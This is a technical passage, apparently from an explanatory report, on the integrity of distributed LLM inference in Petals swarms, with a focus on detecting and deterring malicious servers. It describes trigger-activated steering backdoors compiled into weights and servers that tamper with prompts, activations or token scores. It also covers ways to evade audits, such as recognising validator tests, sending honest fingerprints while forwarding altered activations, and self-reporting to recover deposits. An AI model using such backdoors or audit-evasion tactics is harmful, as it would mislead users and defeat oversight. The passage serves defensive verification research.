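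The condition can also be built into the weights. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* builds a steering change into a model that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt. On several safety-trained models, the change had a high success rate when the trigger was present, and the models kept their safety and general usefulness when it was absent. The experiments used complete models rather than one server's share of a model, but they suggest that ordinary test questions could miss a server with altered weights.

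### Why the position in the chain matters

A server at any position can change a reply, but the position affects what the operator can read and how the damage spreads.

| | First server | Middle server | Last server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the text | every token, by looking up its embedding | activations that the operator has to interpret | activations that the operator has to interpret, plus the next-token probabilities |
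| Most direct change | replace words in the prompt | shift the meaning that later blocks work from | raise or lower the scores of chosen words |
| Other servers' caches it corrupts directly | all of them | those of later servers | none |
| Checksum comparison | applies | applies | does not apply |

The first server can replace the embeddings it receives with those of other words. The later servers then work correctly but answer a different question from the one the user asked. The operator doesn't need to know how the model represents facts or refusals. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), which studies attacks during training, leaves out the two ends of the chain partly because they allow such direct tampering with the prompt. It places its attacker in the middle, where the task is harder because the attacker can't see the prompt or the generated text in plain form.

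When a malicious server runs the model's middle blocks, its changes pass through later blocks run by other people, which may weaken the changes or cause side effects. The operator can study this in advance with the public weights, but usually without knowing the exact prompt or the contents of the other servers' caches.

The last server has the most direct control over the generated text. The output embeddings are public, so its operator can calculate the same probabilities as the client. In principle, the server could write the whole reply by choosing each token and returning activations that make the client almost certain to pick it, even when the client samples randomly. To write a reply that fits the prompt, though, the operator would have to work out the prompt from late activations, as in Qu and colleagues' hardest case.

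An operator with servers at both ends of the chain would not have that problem, because they could read the text at the first server and choose the words at the last. If one person ran 5% of a swarm's servers and clients chose servers at random, that person would have both ends of about one chain in 400. Someone with two fast machines near a particular user would have a much better chance, since Petals clients favour nearby servers at the ends of the chain.

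## Telling a wrong output from a rounding difference

To catch any of these changes, somebody has to compare a server's output with a correct one. An exact comparison doesn't work well, because two honest servers with the same blocks and input often return slightly different numbers. A check has to accept those differences and still reject a wrong output, even when a malicious server keeps its changes small.

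### Why honest servers disagree

A computer stores each activation with limited precision. The 16-bit format fp16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can hold only even numbers, and the computer has to round everything else. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048 + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,048 + 2 = 2,050

In the first sum, 2,049 lies halfway between two numbers that the format can hold, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2,048. This happens each time 1 is added, so both ones are lost. Higher precision makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them. A presentation by the car-parts maker Continental (2026) gives the same example in 64-bit arithmetic, where adding 1 twice to 2^53 leaves it unchanged but adding 2 once increases it.

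Each number that a block calculates is the sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum into parts, works on them at the same time and combines the results. Different GPUs and software versions split it differently. The split can also depend on how many requests a server is processing at once, so a single machine may give different results for the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software. The software always picked the most likely token, but it produced 80 different replies.

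Individual rounding differences are tiny. *TAO* (2025), a system for settling disputes about neural network computations, compared single operations across devices in three models and found typical differences between 0.000001 and 0.00001. Some operations had larger differences, but the differences did not grow steadily with depth. Shi and colleagues point out that differences are larger at lower precision, including in the 16-bit formats in which most language models run.

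In Petals, compression also makes outputs differ. A server that holds its blocks at 4 bits computes with slightly different weights from one that holds them at 8 bits. Both may be honest, but their outputs can differ by much more than rounding alone would cause. A fair check would have to use the same compression as the server, so whoever runs it would need to know which format the server is supposed to use.

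Petals also compresses the activations to 8 bits before sending them, which rounds each number to the nearest of a limited set of levels. Suppose the levels are 0.01 apart and two servers calculate 0.1249 and 0.1251. They send 0.12 and 0.13, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes 0.01. The checker has to compress its own result the same way and allow for some numbers to differ by one level.

### Why an ordinary hash fails

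A cryptographic hash turns any amount of data into a short code. Identical data always gives the same code, but changing a single bit of the data changes about half the bits of the code. Hashes therefore suit the checksum comparison in Petals, where two recipients should hold exact copies of one array, but not a comparison between two separate computations. In fp16, a computer stores 2,048 as 0110100000000000 and 2,050 as 0110100000000001. Only the last bit differs, but the hashes look unrelated, so nobody can tell from them how close the numbers were. A checker that compared hashes would reject a server for one rounding difference just as it would reject a server that sent random numbers.

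Rounding the numbers before hashing them doesn't solve this. Suppose two honest servers differ by 0.00001 on every activation and both round to the nearest 0.01. A given pair of numbers falls on opposite sides of a rounding boundary about 0.1% of the time. One mismatch among BLOOM's 14,336 activations per token is enough to change the hash. If the mismatches are independent, the chance that the hashes agree is

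0.999^14,336 ≈ 1 in 1.7 million

This is an obstacle for the deposit scheme that Petals' authors proposed in 2022, which relies on hashes of servers' outputs.

Outputs can be compared exactly if every machine does its additions in the same order. According to Karvonen and colleagues, special GPU programs can already ensure this when the model, software and device are all fixed. Members of a private swarm could agree to use the same GPU and software, but volunteers in a public swarm use whatever hardware they own.

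A server could instead attach a mathematical proof that it did the computation correctly, but these proofs are slow to generate. With zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, proving one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds, on top of 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, the proofs for a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the layers, and covers models of up to 70 billion parameters.

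### How a check with a tolerance works

Most practical checks repeat the computation and allow a small difference:

1. The server runs its blocks and records its output, or a short *fingerprint* calculated from it.
2. The checker runs the same blocks on the same input, using a machine and software it trusts.
3. The checker measures the distance between the two results. If the server supplied only a fingerprint, the checker calculates one from its own result and compares the fingerprints.
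4. If the distance is within the tolerance, the checker accepts the output. Otherwise it rejects it.

A common measure is the relative distance, which divides the size of the difference by the size of the reference result:

distance = ‖received − reference‖ / ‖reference‖

The bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, let the reference be (3, 4), which has length 5. If a server returns (3.003, 4.004), the difference is (0.003, 0.004), with length 0.005, and the distance is 0.1%. If it returns (3.3, 4.4), the distance is 10%. A tolerance of 0.2% would accept the first answer and reject the second.

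To set the tolerance, the checker runs the same inputs on several honest machines and records how far apart their results are. The tolerance therefore depends heavily on which machines are chosen. Karvonen and colleagues tried to pool results from two kinds of data-centre GPU and two software packages. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching to the Hugging Face package produced differences about as large as those from compressing the attention cache to 8 bits, an error they wanted to detect. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for that model. Setting a tolerance for a public Petals swarm would be harder still, because its volunteers also use many kinds of consumer GPU. A tolerance wide enough for all of them might also accept a good deal of cheating.

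A narrow tolerance can also lead a check to reject honest outputs. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of honest outputs and a checker applies it once to each server in an honest chain of 22, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.99^22, or 20%. Shi and colleagues note that designers usually choose to avoid rejecting honest servers. When they ran honest computations with three recent models, three of the checks they tested, including TAO, raised no false alarms. The fourth, a statistical monitor for decentralised training called SENTINEL, rejected between 2% and 88% of the honest runs, depending on the model.

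A single limit on total distance doesn't account for where the difference lies. Shi and colleagues compared honest results from two types of GPU and found that 1% of the positions in the activations typically accounted for 87% of the squared difference in Gemma 4 31B and 15% in Muse Glimmer 30B. *TAO* also checks how the errors are distributed, so it can reject an output whose total error looks normal.

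### TOPLOC and DiFR

TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, is for providers that run a whole model. The provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer, encodes them as a polynomial to save space, and sends this fingerprint with the text. The checker runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and compares the same activations. It already has every token, so it can process the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token as the provider did.

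This makes checking much faster than generating. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a reasoning model on text generated by untrusted machines, used TOPLOC and reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Its checkers can save more time by testing only a random sample. Operators don't know which outputs will be tested and lose rewards for bad ones, so they have a reason to compute all of them correctly.

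Karvonen and colleagues criticise TOPLOC for using one fixed threshold for all models, which they say fails to detect small deviations such as compressed weights. When they instead trained a separate classifier on TOPLOC's fingerprints for each setting, it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from relatively few tokens.

Their own work, DiFR, offers two methods. *Activation-DiFR* also uses a fingerprint of the activations, but calculates it differently. The provider and the checker use a shared random seed to generate the same table of random numbers, P. The table has as many columns as there are activations but only a few rows, for example eight. Each of them multiplies its activations by P, which gives eight numbers, and the checker measures the distance between the two results:

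distance = ‖P × provider's activations − P × checker's activations‖

Random tables like this one approximately preserve distances, so two sets of activations that are far apart will usually have fingerprints that are far apart.

*Token-DiFR* needs no fingerprint, because it works from the generated text. Many programs draw tokens at random by adding random noise to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the checker knows the random seed, it can add the same noise and see which token it would have picked. For each position, it then calculates

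gap = total of the checker's token − total of the provider's token

Suppose the checker's totals are 5.20 for "on", 5.18 for "down" and 3.10 for "under". If the provider picked "on", the gap is zero. If it picked "down", the gap is only 0.02, and a rounding difference could easily be the reason. If it picked "under", the gap is 2.10, which is much more suspicious.

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. But a slightly faulty provider also matches on most tokens, often more than 95%. If the true rates were 98% and 95%, a 300-token reply would contain about 6 mismatches from an honest provider and 15 from a faulty one. Token-DiFR therefore averages the gaps over many tokens.

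Karvonen and colleagues tested the methods on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. They measured accuracy by AUC, a score that is 1 for perfect separation of honest and faulty samples and 0.5 for guessing, and considered only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest samples. The table shows their results for 4-bit weights and how much extra data each method needs. The last column shows their hardest test of the fingerprints, in which the provider compressed its attention cache to 8 bits and the checker used a different type of GPU.

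| Method | What the checker compares | Tokens needed to detect 4-bit weights | Extra data per token in the hardest fingerprint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | largest activations of the final layer | relatively few | 32 bytes |
| Activation-DiFR | random projection of the activations | 2 | 7.25 bytes |
| Token-DiFR | generated tokens | within 300 | none, since it uses no fingerprint |

Token-DiFR typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a compressed attention cache. Activation-DiFR needed about four tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

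These are good results for catching a lazy or badly configured provider, whose errors affect every reply, but they give little evidence about catching a server that alters one reply in a thousand. A checker that tests a random 1% of requests would test an altered reply only once every 100,000 requests on average. Averaging over many replies would also dilute the evidence from the altered one.

### Which check would suit a Petals server

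Token-DiFR can show that a Petals chain went wrong but not which server was responsible, because every server in the chain contributes to every token. Karvonen and colleagues also designed it to check whether a provider drew its tokens fairly, which Petals users don't need because the client draws the tokens itself.

TOPLOC in its original form has a similar limitation. It fingerprints the final layer's activations, which only the last server in a chain produces, but a mismatch there could come from any server. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also questions relying on last-layer fingerprints, partly because the checker needs a GPU to run the model again. Its method has the provider commit to its calculations and then audits selected layers, with overheads under 1%. In a Petals chain, the audit would have to include layers from every server, or some volunteers would go unchecked.

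Activation-DiFR looks like the best fit of the three. The projection works on any list of activations, so a checker could apply it to the output of each server's last block. But its tests covered complete models on data-centre GPUs, so a swarm would have to measure its own tolerances for every group of blocks.

A Petals client could often do without fingerprints, which are meant to avoid sending and storing full activations. Each server already sends its full output to the client, and that output contains more information than a fingerprint. Fingerprints would still save space in a long-term record. For a text of 2,048 tokens, fingerprints of 7.25 bytes per token would take 15 KB per server, compared with 59 MB for the saved inputs.

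The fingerprint has to come from the activations that actually went to the next server. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider with compressed weights would also have to run the correct model to produce a valid fingerprint, and so would save nothing by cheating. But an attacker who wants to change a reply may be willing to do the extra work, and could send a correct fingerprint to the checker and altered activations down the chain. This fails if the client calculates the fingerprint from the array it received and the checksums show that the next server received the same array.

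### Finding the server at fault

Suppose the second of four servers returns a wrong result and the other three compute correctly. If a checker runs the whole model from the prompt and compares its results with each server's output, the third and fourth servers will also appear to be wrong, because they received bad input. To find the faulty server, the checker has to replay each server's part of the model, or *stage*, on the input that server actually received.

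| Server | Compared with a correct run from the prompt | Compared with a replay on the input it received |
|---|---|---|
| First | match | match |
| Second | mismatch | mismatch |
| Third | mismatch | match |
| Fourth | mismatch | match |

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised AI systems, extended TOPLOC to models split across machines in its 2025 SYNTHETIC-2 release. According to Shi and colleagues, the extension replays the stages one after another to identify the first faulty machine, but only after the ordinary check has failed. This saves work because the checker doesn't have to examine every server after every reply.

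Petals has no such procedure, but its clients already keep most of the data that one would need. The saved inputs for the third server are also the outputs of the second. A replay could go like this:

1. The client gives the checker the saved inputs for every server, along with the last server's outputs. It would have to start saving those outputs, since the recovery procedure doesn't need them.
2. The checker runs the first server's blocks over all of that server's inputs, from the start of the session. This rebuilds the attention cache, as a replacement server does after a disconnection.
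3. It compares the results with the saved inputs for the second server.
4. If they match within the tolerance, the checker moves on to the second server. It starts from the saved inputs again, not from its own results, so that small differences don't carry over.
5. The first server whose output falls outside the tolerance is the one at fault.

Each stage starts from saved data, so several checkers could work on different stages at once. Together they would repeat the whole computation, but faster than the original servers did, because they can process many tokens at a time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a three- to fivefold speed-up for this. The client needs another machine for the replay, and in the 2023 proposal, trusted participants do this job.

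The checker must also be able to trust the records. A dishonest client could accuse an honest server by handing over false inputs. Signed activations, as in *VeriLLM*, would stop an accuser from inventing an output and attributing it to someone else. A Petals client doesn't need signatures just to decide which servers to avoid, because it can rely on its own records.

*Integrity of peer-to-peer distributed LLM inference under malicious nodes* (Cihangiroglu and Nocera, 2026) also deals with dishonest participants. Shi and colleagues count it among earlier efforts to trace faults to a particular machine.

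### When every stage passes and the answer is still wrong

Replay works only if the culprit's error is larger than the tolerance, but smaller errors can still matter. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that nearly correct results at every stage do not guarantee a nearly correct final answer.

The proof concerns a checker that tests one layer at a time. The checker recomputes each layer from the previous layer's reported output and accepts the reported result if no number is off by more than a tolerance δ. Zamir shows that for any network of a standard type, someone could build a second network that gives exactly the same answers when computed correctly. In this second network, a cheater can set the final output to almost anything within its normal range and still pass every check.

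The second network contains some extra numbers that are always zero in a correct run. Each layer multiplies them by a factor g, and the last layer multiplies them by a weight M and adds them to the output. As long as they stay at zero, they have no effect. If the cheater changes one of them by δ in the first of k layers and computes everything else exactly, the output changes by

δ × g^(k−2) × M

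In Zamir's example, δ is 0.001, g is 2 and the network has 20 layers. The error doubles 18 times, from 0.001 to about 262. With M at about 0.15, an ordinary size for a weight, the output changes by 40, enough to move a token's score from −20 to 20.

The theorem shows that a tolerance for each layer guarantees nothing about the answer unless we also know how the model magnifies errors. It doesn't show that anyone could exploit this in BLOOM, because BLOOM has no known extra numbers of this kind and a volunteer can't add them to the copies on other people's servers. Zamir also warns against assuming that a network has no such weakness. Someone who published a fine-tuned model could have built one in, and benchmark tests wouldn't reveal it because the model's correct answers would be unchanged.

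In split language models, the harmful changes that Shi and colleagues studied were about as small as ordinary rounding differences, and existing checks often failed to identify the server responsible.

A checker could also run the whole model from the prompt and compare the final token scores, which would directly measure the effect on the answer. This could show that a reply was wrong even when every stage had passed its own check. It would not show which server was at fault, and the checker would need access to all the blocks.

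Exact arithmetic would remove the problem, because with zero tolerance only one set of results can pass, and a chain of correct stages must give the correct answer. *Seal, Then Sample* comes close by running the model in integers, which computers can add in any order without rounding. But some of its steps still permit a range of approximate results, and the paper leaves open whether all of them would lead to the same tokens.

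## The 2022 proposal: deposits, output hashes and bounty hunters

Identifying a faulty server does little to deter others. In the first Petals paper, Borzunov and colleagues suggested penalizing servers that return wrong results. Their outline is two paragraphs long, with no experiment or calculation, and many details are still open.

### From deposit to payout

The scheme relies on the points that servers would earn for hosting blocks:

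1. A server deposits some of its points as a *pledge* that its outputs are correct. This is voluntary, and the server may charge more for its work in return.
2. For each request, the server runs its blocks, returns the output and publishes a cryptographic hash of the input and output.
3. Someone who has the input runs the same blocks on it and compares the result with the published hash.
4. If the two don't match, that person takes the case to a trusted third party.
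5. If the third party confirms the mismatch, the finder can claim the server's deposit.

The finder might be a user who suspects a wrong answer. The user's client holds no blocks, so it could send its saved inputs to another server with the same blocks and compare the outputs. A clear difference would mean at least one of the servers was wrong, and the third party could determine which.

The finder might also be a *bounty hunter*, who sends requests to many servers hoping to catch an error. Petals clients can request a forward pass through a single server's blocks, so a hunter doesn't need a whole chain to test one server. Hunters could catch a lazy server whose outputs are only slightly worse than they should be, even though an ordinary client would probably never question those outputs.

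Because deposits are voluntary, a client would have to avoid servers that haven't made one. If one server in five had no deposit, a randomly chosen chain of 22 servers would almost certainly include at least one such server.

### What the published hash proves

Suppose a client complains that a server's output turned "Paris" into "Rome". Without a published hash, the operator could reply that the server sent correct activations and the client made up the wrong ones. With one, the client can give the input and output to the third party, who hashes them. If the result matches the published hash, the operator can't deny that the server returned that output. This also protects honest servers, because a client who swaps in a different input or output can't reproduce the published hash.

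The hash doesn't show that the output was right. A server can hash random numbers as easily as correct activations, so someone still has to repeat the computation to check it.

The client also has to check each output against its hash when it arrives. A malicious server could compute the correct output and publish its hash, but send the client an altered output. The client could detect the mismatch and reject the output, but it couldn't claim the deposit, because nobody else could tell whether the server or the client had altered it. If servers signed their activations, as in *VeriLLM*, the client could prove that the altered output came from the server.

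During text generation, one hash is not enough to settle a dispute. When the client sends the embedding of "on", the server's output also depends on the keys and values it stored for "A cat sat". To repeat the computation, the third party needs every earlier input in the session, and it must be able to use the published hashes to check that these inputs are genuine and in the right order. The hashes take little space, about 140 KB for a 200-token reply from 22 servers (4,400 hashes of 32 bytes each).

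### When cheating stops paying

Let g be the number of points a server gains by cheating on one request, p the chance that it gets caught for that request, and D its deposit. On average, cheating once earns

g − p × D

Cheating therefore loses points on average when pD is greater than g, so the deposit must be larger than g/p. If a server gains 1 point per cheated request and someone audits one request in 1,000, the deposit must exceed 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 points.

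The same condition applies to a server that cheats on every request until someone catches it. On average it handles 1,000 requests, gains 1,000 points and then loses its deposit. The condition is only approximate, because a server that loses its deposit may also lose future customers and an audit doesn't always lead to a payout. The table shows how the required deposit changes with the assumptions.

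| Assumption | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| Gain of 1 point, one audit per 1,000 requests, every audited cheat leads to a payout | 1,000 points |
| Same, but half of the audits miss the cheat | 2,000 points |
| Same as the first row, but the server cheats on 500 more requests before the third party decides | 1,500 points |
| Same as the first row, but the altered reply is worth 50,000 points to the operator | 50 million points |

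An operator could also try to withdraw the deposit before anyone proves the cheating. After an operator requests a withdrawal, the swarm would have to hold the deposit for at least as long as a dispute normally takes.

### Cheating repeatedly under one deposit

A deposit covers many requests, and it becomes a weaker deterrent if each proven cheat costs the server only part of it. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses services in which operators put up cryptocurrency as a *stake* and lose a fixed fraction of what remains each time an audit catches them. Each penalty is therefore smaller than the last, but the gain from each cheated request stays the same.

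Suppose a swarm took 20% of the remaining deposit for each proven cheat, with the same gain and audit rate as before. The condition for a single request would call for a deposit of 5,000 points, because 20% of 5,000 is 1,000. A server that kept cheating would then do as follows on average:

| Time caught | Deposit before the penalty | Penalty | Gain since it was last caught | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
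| First | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second | 4,000 | 800 | 1,000 | +200 |
| Third | 3,200 | 640 | 1,000 | +360 |
| Fourth | 2,560 | 512 | 1,000 | +488 |

The deposit should be larger if operators expect to stay longer. Shang and colleagues represent this expectation with a discount factor, roughly the chance that an operator remains for another round. With a factor of 95%, 1% of requests audited and a 20% penalty, the deposit has to be about 4% larger than under the condition for a single request. As the factor approaches 100%, the required deposit grows without limit, because total penalties can never exceed the original deposit while the gains from cheating keep adding up.

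Shang and colleagues estimate that operators on three existing services, including VeriLLM, could earn between 1.5% and 8% more by cheating in this way. These percentages look too high. For settings comparable to EigenAI's, another of the three, they report 5.4% to 8.2%, but their formula gives about 0.9% when the stake just meets the single-request condition.

Petals' scheme avoids the problem because the finder takes the whole deposit. Shang and colleagues prove that the single-request condition is sufficient in that case, as long as a caught operator has to leave for good. In their simulations, every cheating strategy did at least 84% worse than honest work when the whole deposit was taken. In a public swarm, though, a caught operator could come back under a new identity with a new deposit and lose no future income. The lost deposit alone would then have to outweigh the gain from cheating.

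### Whether anyone would check

The condition for deterrence assumes a steady rate of audits, but bounty hunters only have a reason to check servers while there are cheaters to catch. Suppose a test costs a hunter 2 points, including the server's fee and the repeated computation, and the deposit is 1,000 points. If servers cheat on one request in 100, a test earns the hunter 10 points on average. If they cheat on one in 1,000, it earns only 1 point on average, and the hunter loses money. Hunters would stop once cheating fell below one request in 500, and cheating would become safer again. To keep the audit rate steady, someone would have to pay for tests that find nothing.

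Targeted attacks are even harder for bounty hunters to find, because the hunters' tests may never include the topic that triggers the altered output. The affected client has the evidence but may not suspect anything.

Operators could also claim their own deposits by reporting one of their wrong outputs through a second account. They know which outputs were wrong, so they can report one before anyone else does. The swarm could prevent a full refund by destroying part of each forfeited deposit. If it destroyed half, an operator who always reported first would lose only that half, so the deposit in the example would have to exceed 2,000 points.

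### Honest servers that lose their deposits

The scheme's description assumes that anyone with the input can recompute the output and compare hashes, but rounding differences usually give honest servers different hashes. If the third party required identical hashes, an honest server would lose its deposit in almost every audit run on different hardware. Each token is a separate request, so with one audit per 1,000 requests, the server would lose its deposit after about five 200-token replies.

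The third party could instead use the hash only to confirm which output the server returned, and then compare that output with its own result within a tolerance. For its own checks, *VeriLLM* assumes that honest results almost always fall within some distance ρ of a noise-free result. Two honest results would then almost always be less than 2ρ apart, so the third party could award a deposit only when the server's output is at least 2ρ from its own. Smaller changes would go unpunished, including some that alter the answer. The finder would need the server's full output as well as the input, so fewer people could bring a case.

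Even a fairly accurate check puts honest servers at risk. If it wrongly rejects 1% of honest outputs and someone audits one request in 1,000, an honest server loses its deposit about once every 100,000 requests, or 500 replies. The average loss is 0.01 points per request, but the server loses all 1,000 points at once. Shang and colleagues give this as a reason why existing services take only part of the stake. Petals' designers therefore have to choose between taking the whole deposit, which ruins honest servers after a false alarm, and taking part of it, which makes repeated cheating profitable.

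Hunters could make false alarms more common because they choose the inputs and are paid for any confirmed mismatch, whether or not the server cheated. A hunter could look for unusual activations for which outputs from different GPUs differ more than normal, then send them to servers with deposits. Requiring accusers to put down a deposit too would discourage careless claims, but not claims they expect to be confirmed.

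A bug can also make a server return wrong results to other users. For this reason, the developers ask people who change the server code to test it in a private swarm (Petals' *FAQ*, last edited in July 2023). Under the deposit scheme, a volunteer who skipped this test and returned wrong results would lose as much as someone who cheated deliberately.

### The third party and private text

Borzunov and colleagues don't say who the third party would be. It would need to load only the weights of the accused server's blocks. According to the FAQ, the weights of one BLOOM block take up 2.5 GiB of GPU memory at 8 bits, so settling a dispute about a server with three blocks would take 7.5 GiB for the weights, plus working memory.

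The harder requirement is that the third party be trustworthy. A dishonest one could work with a false accuser to take any deposit in the swarm and split it. A committee would make this more difficult, and *VeriLLM* draws its checkers at random from a larger group. But every extra member has to repeat the computation, and somebody has to pay for that work.

Clients would also have to give the third party their saved inputs, and inputs from any point in the chain can reveal much of the prompt. A client with a confidential document might prefer to accept the loss. Bounty hunters don't have this problem because they can make up their test prompts.

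The hashes could leak text even without a dispute. After the first round, the client sends the first server one token's embedding at a time. If the server published a separate hash of each input, anyone could hash every embedding in the public table and look up each token of the reply. A single hash of the input and output together would be much harder to reverse, because the output also depends on the prompt. The client and server could also agree on a secret random number and include it in each hash.

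### Attackers who want the altered answer

A deposit works best against lazy servers, which gain only the computation they skip. An operator who wants to change what someone reads may value one altered reply far more than any deposit a volunteer could afford.

Points are a weak deterrent for such an operator. In the FAQ, Petals' developers describe them as "game" points for use inside the system and say they don't plan to let people exchange them for money. Someone who could make money from an altered reply would lose only priority on the swarm and perhaps some other rewards.

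Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "still leaves a chance of receiving wrong outputs". They argue that it makes cheating costly and gives people a reason to expose malicious servers quickly. Even so, the client has usually read the wrong answer before anyone proves the mismatch. The deposit goes to whoever found the mismatch, so a client harmed by a server that a hunter later exposed would get nothing.

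### Whether Petals ever used points or deposits

Petals appears never to have introduced either. As of the July 2023 FAQ, the developers were still working on "bloom points", which volunteers would be able to spend on faster service or "increased security guarantees". They planned to run the points centrally because that was easier to build and maintain, although the rest of Petals is decentralised. They did not want to use a blockchain.

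Their model was the *kudos* system of AI Horde, a service that generates images and text on volunteers' computers. According to AI Horde's *Kudos*, the service assigns each job a value and awards that many kudos to the machine that completes it. Machines also earn a small amount for every ten minutes they are online. A lazy server could therefore earn kudos without computing anything.

In their December 2023 paper, Borzunov and colleagues still referred to rewards as a future feature ("when rewards are introduced"), but they had dropped the deposits and hashes and proposed trusted validator peers instead. Petals' last release had come out three months earlier. In a later README, from the time of Llama 3.1, its developers still thanked volunteers with a mention on the swarm monitor rather than with points, so servers had nothing to deposit.

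## The 2023 proposal: validator peers, bans and duplicate chains

In Appendix H of the second Petals paper, Borzunov and colleagues propose *validator peers*, a few trusted machines that would test every server. They also suggest that clients protect themselves by running the same request through several chains. The outline is as short as the one from 2022 and also includes no experiments.

### Trusted testers instead of open accusation

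The validators' original job would be to hand out reward points, by visiting all available servers from time to time and crediting the owners. The security proposal adds a second job:

1. A validator sends each server random requests of different types.
2. It compares the server's answers with results it knows to be right.
3. If an answer is wrong, it bans the server and may also take away the points the server has earned.

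This avoids several problems of the deposit scheme. A validator has both outputs in full, so it can accept small differences between them instead of comparing hashes. It makes up its own test prompts, so no user has to hand private text to a third party. Bounty hunters would lose interest once cheating became rare, but validators can keep testing at the same rate. Volunteers also don't need points to start.

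The drawback of the 2023 scheme is that a few validators both make accusations and decide them, whereas under the 2022 scheme anyone with the input could build a case and a third party would decide it. Appendix H describes no appeal process and no way for users to report answers they suspect are wrong. The wording ("we can run a few validator peers") suggests that the Petals team would run the validators, which fits its plan to manage points centrally.

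A validator also needs correct answers to check servers' outputs against. It can compute these without holding all of BLOOM at once, by loading one group of blocks, running a set of test inputs through it and moving on to the next group. It would have to replace the tests regularly, since server operators could record them and share the answers.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a server returns wrong results for a share c of its requests, chosen at random, and a validator sends it n tests. The server answers each test correctly with probability 1 − c, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − c)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is

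1 − (1 − c)^n

| Share of requests answered wrongly | 10 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

A 95% chance of detecting a server that alters a fraction c of requests takes about 3/c tests, or about 3,000 if the server alters one request in a thousand.

How many wrong results users get before a server is caught depends on how often validators test it relative to how often users send it requests. Suppose a server gets 1,000 user requests and 10 tests a day. If it cheats on 1% of both, it sends users 10 wrong results a day and is caught after 10 days on average. If it cheats on 10%, it sends 100 a day and is caught after one day on average. Users get about 100 wrong results either way, so an operator gains nothing by cheating less often, and validators can only reduce the number by testing more.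 During text generation each token is a separate request, so those 100 results could all fall in one reply or affect 100 different ones.

The same formula applies to honest servers that fail a test because of rounding. If a test wrongly rejects 1% of honest outputs, an honest server has a 95% chance of being banned within 300 tests. To keep that chance at 0.3%, the test must wrongly reject no more than one honest output in 100,000. Validators could wait for several failures before banning a server, but they still couldn't tell a server that cheats on 1% of requests from an honest one that fails 1% of tests.

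Lin and Zhang found a similar limit for their Open Inference Market, where a worker caught cheating loses its pending earnings. In their model, the false-alarm rate must be low enough compared with the detection rate for audits to deter cheating without driving honest workers away. If honest workers tolerate losing 1% of their income to false accusations and audits detect 90% of cheating, the false-alarm rate must be at most 0.9%. A larger network or a longer waiting period for payment doesn't relax this limit.

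### Why tests have to look like users' requests

The detection formula assumes that a server is as likely to cheat on a test as on a user's request. Suppose the server's operator recognises 90% of the tests and answers those correctly. A server that cheats on 1% of users' requests then cheats on 0.1% of tests, and the chance of catching it within 300 tests falls from 95% to 26%. If the operator recognises every test, the chance is zero. Borzunov and colleagues therefore wanted tests to be "difficult to distinguish from requests of typical users".

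The 2023 proposal doesn't explain how to disguise validators, and servers could recognize a careless one in several ways. A few machines that contact every server on a schedule are easy to spot, and operators could share a list of their identifiers. Random numbers would not resemble the activations of real text, so to test a server in the middle of the model, a validator would first have to run a real prompt through the earlier blocks. A client generating text keeps a session open and sends one token after another, so a single forward pass looks more like fine-tuning. Servers now pass their outputs directly to the next server, so a request for the middle blocks that names no next server might also look like a test.

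A validator would probably be hardest to detect if it acted as a client. It could keep changing its identity, generate text through an ordinary chain of servers, and then rerun each server's part on a machine it trusts. Servers could recognize it only by the subject of the conversation.

That clue is enough for a server to carry out an attack that activates only on a trigger, such as a company's name. For such a server, c is zero on the tests, even if it is high for the affected users. More tests help only if one of them contains the trigger.

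### Checking real work afterwards

A checker can avoid both problems by examining real requests after the server has answered them, as in *VeriLLM*. This system groups machines by the part of the model they hold. For each request, a coordinating machine called the scheduler picks one member of each group to do the work and several others to check it. It uses a *verifiable random function*, whose outputs nobody can predict but anyone can check afterwards. The scheduler also records the activations that pass between groups. Once the reply is complete, the checkers run their blocks over these records, processing all the tokens at once.

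*VeriLLM* also makes checking jobs look like new prompts. Both arrive through the same interface and in the same format, so an operator can't set a machine to process users' requests properly and skip the checks. The two look alike only while the machine processes the initial text, because a live request then goes on to generate tokens one by one. The operator can tell at that point that the work is live, but this doesn't help them cheat, since other machines will check the result.

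The checkers must also prove that they did their share of the checking. Each commits to its result before a random draw determines which numbers it must reveal. A checker that skipped the computation would have to guess those numbers in advance.

According to *VeriLLM*, checking a reply takes about 1% as much work as generating it. The reported overhead was 0.78% in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply. The paper's timings suggest 3.5%, since recomputation took 33 of the 1,372 milliseconds per request and recording the results on a blockchain took another 15. Even that is far less time than generating the reply again would take. However, the test used ten machines and a small model, and recomputation could take longer on a mixed collection of home GPUs. The checks caught over 99.8% of the attacks in the experiments, which included compressed weights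 and forged replies. Those attacks affect the output much more broadly than a small change aimed at one word.

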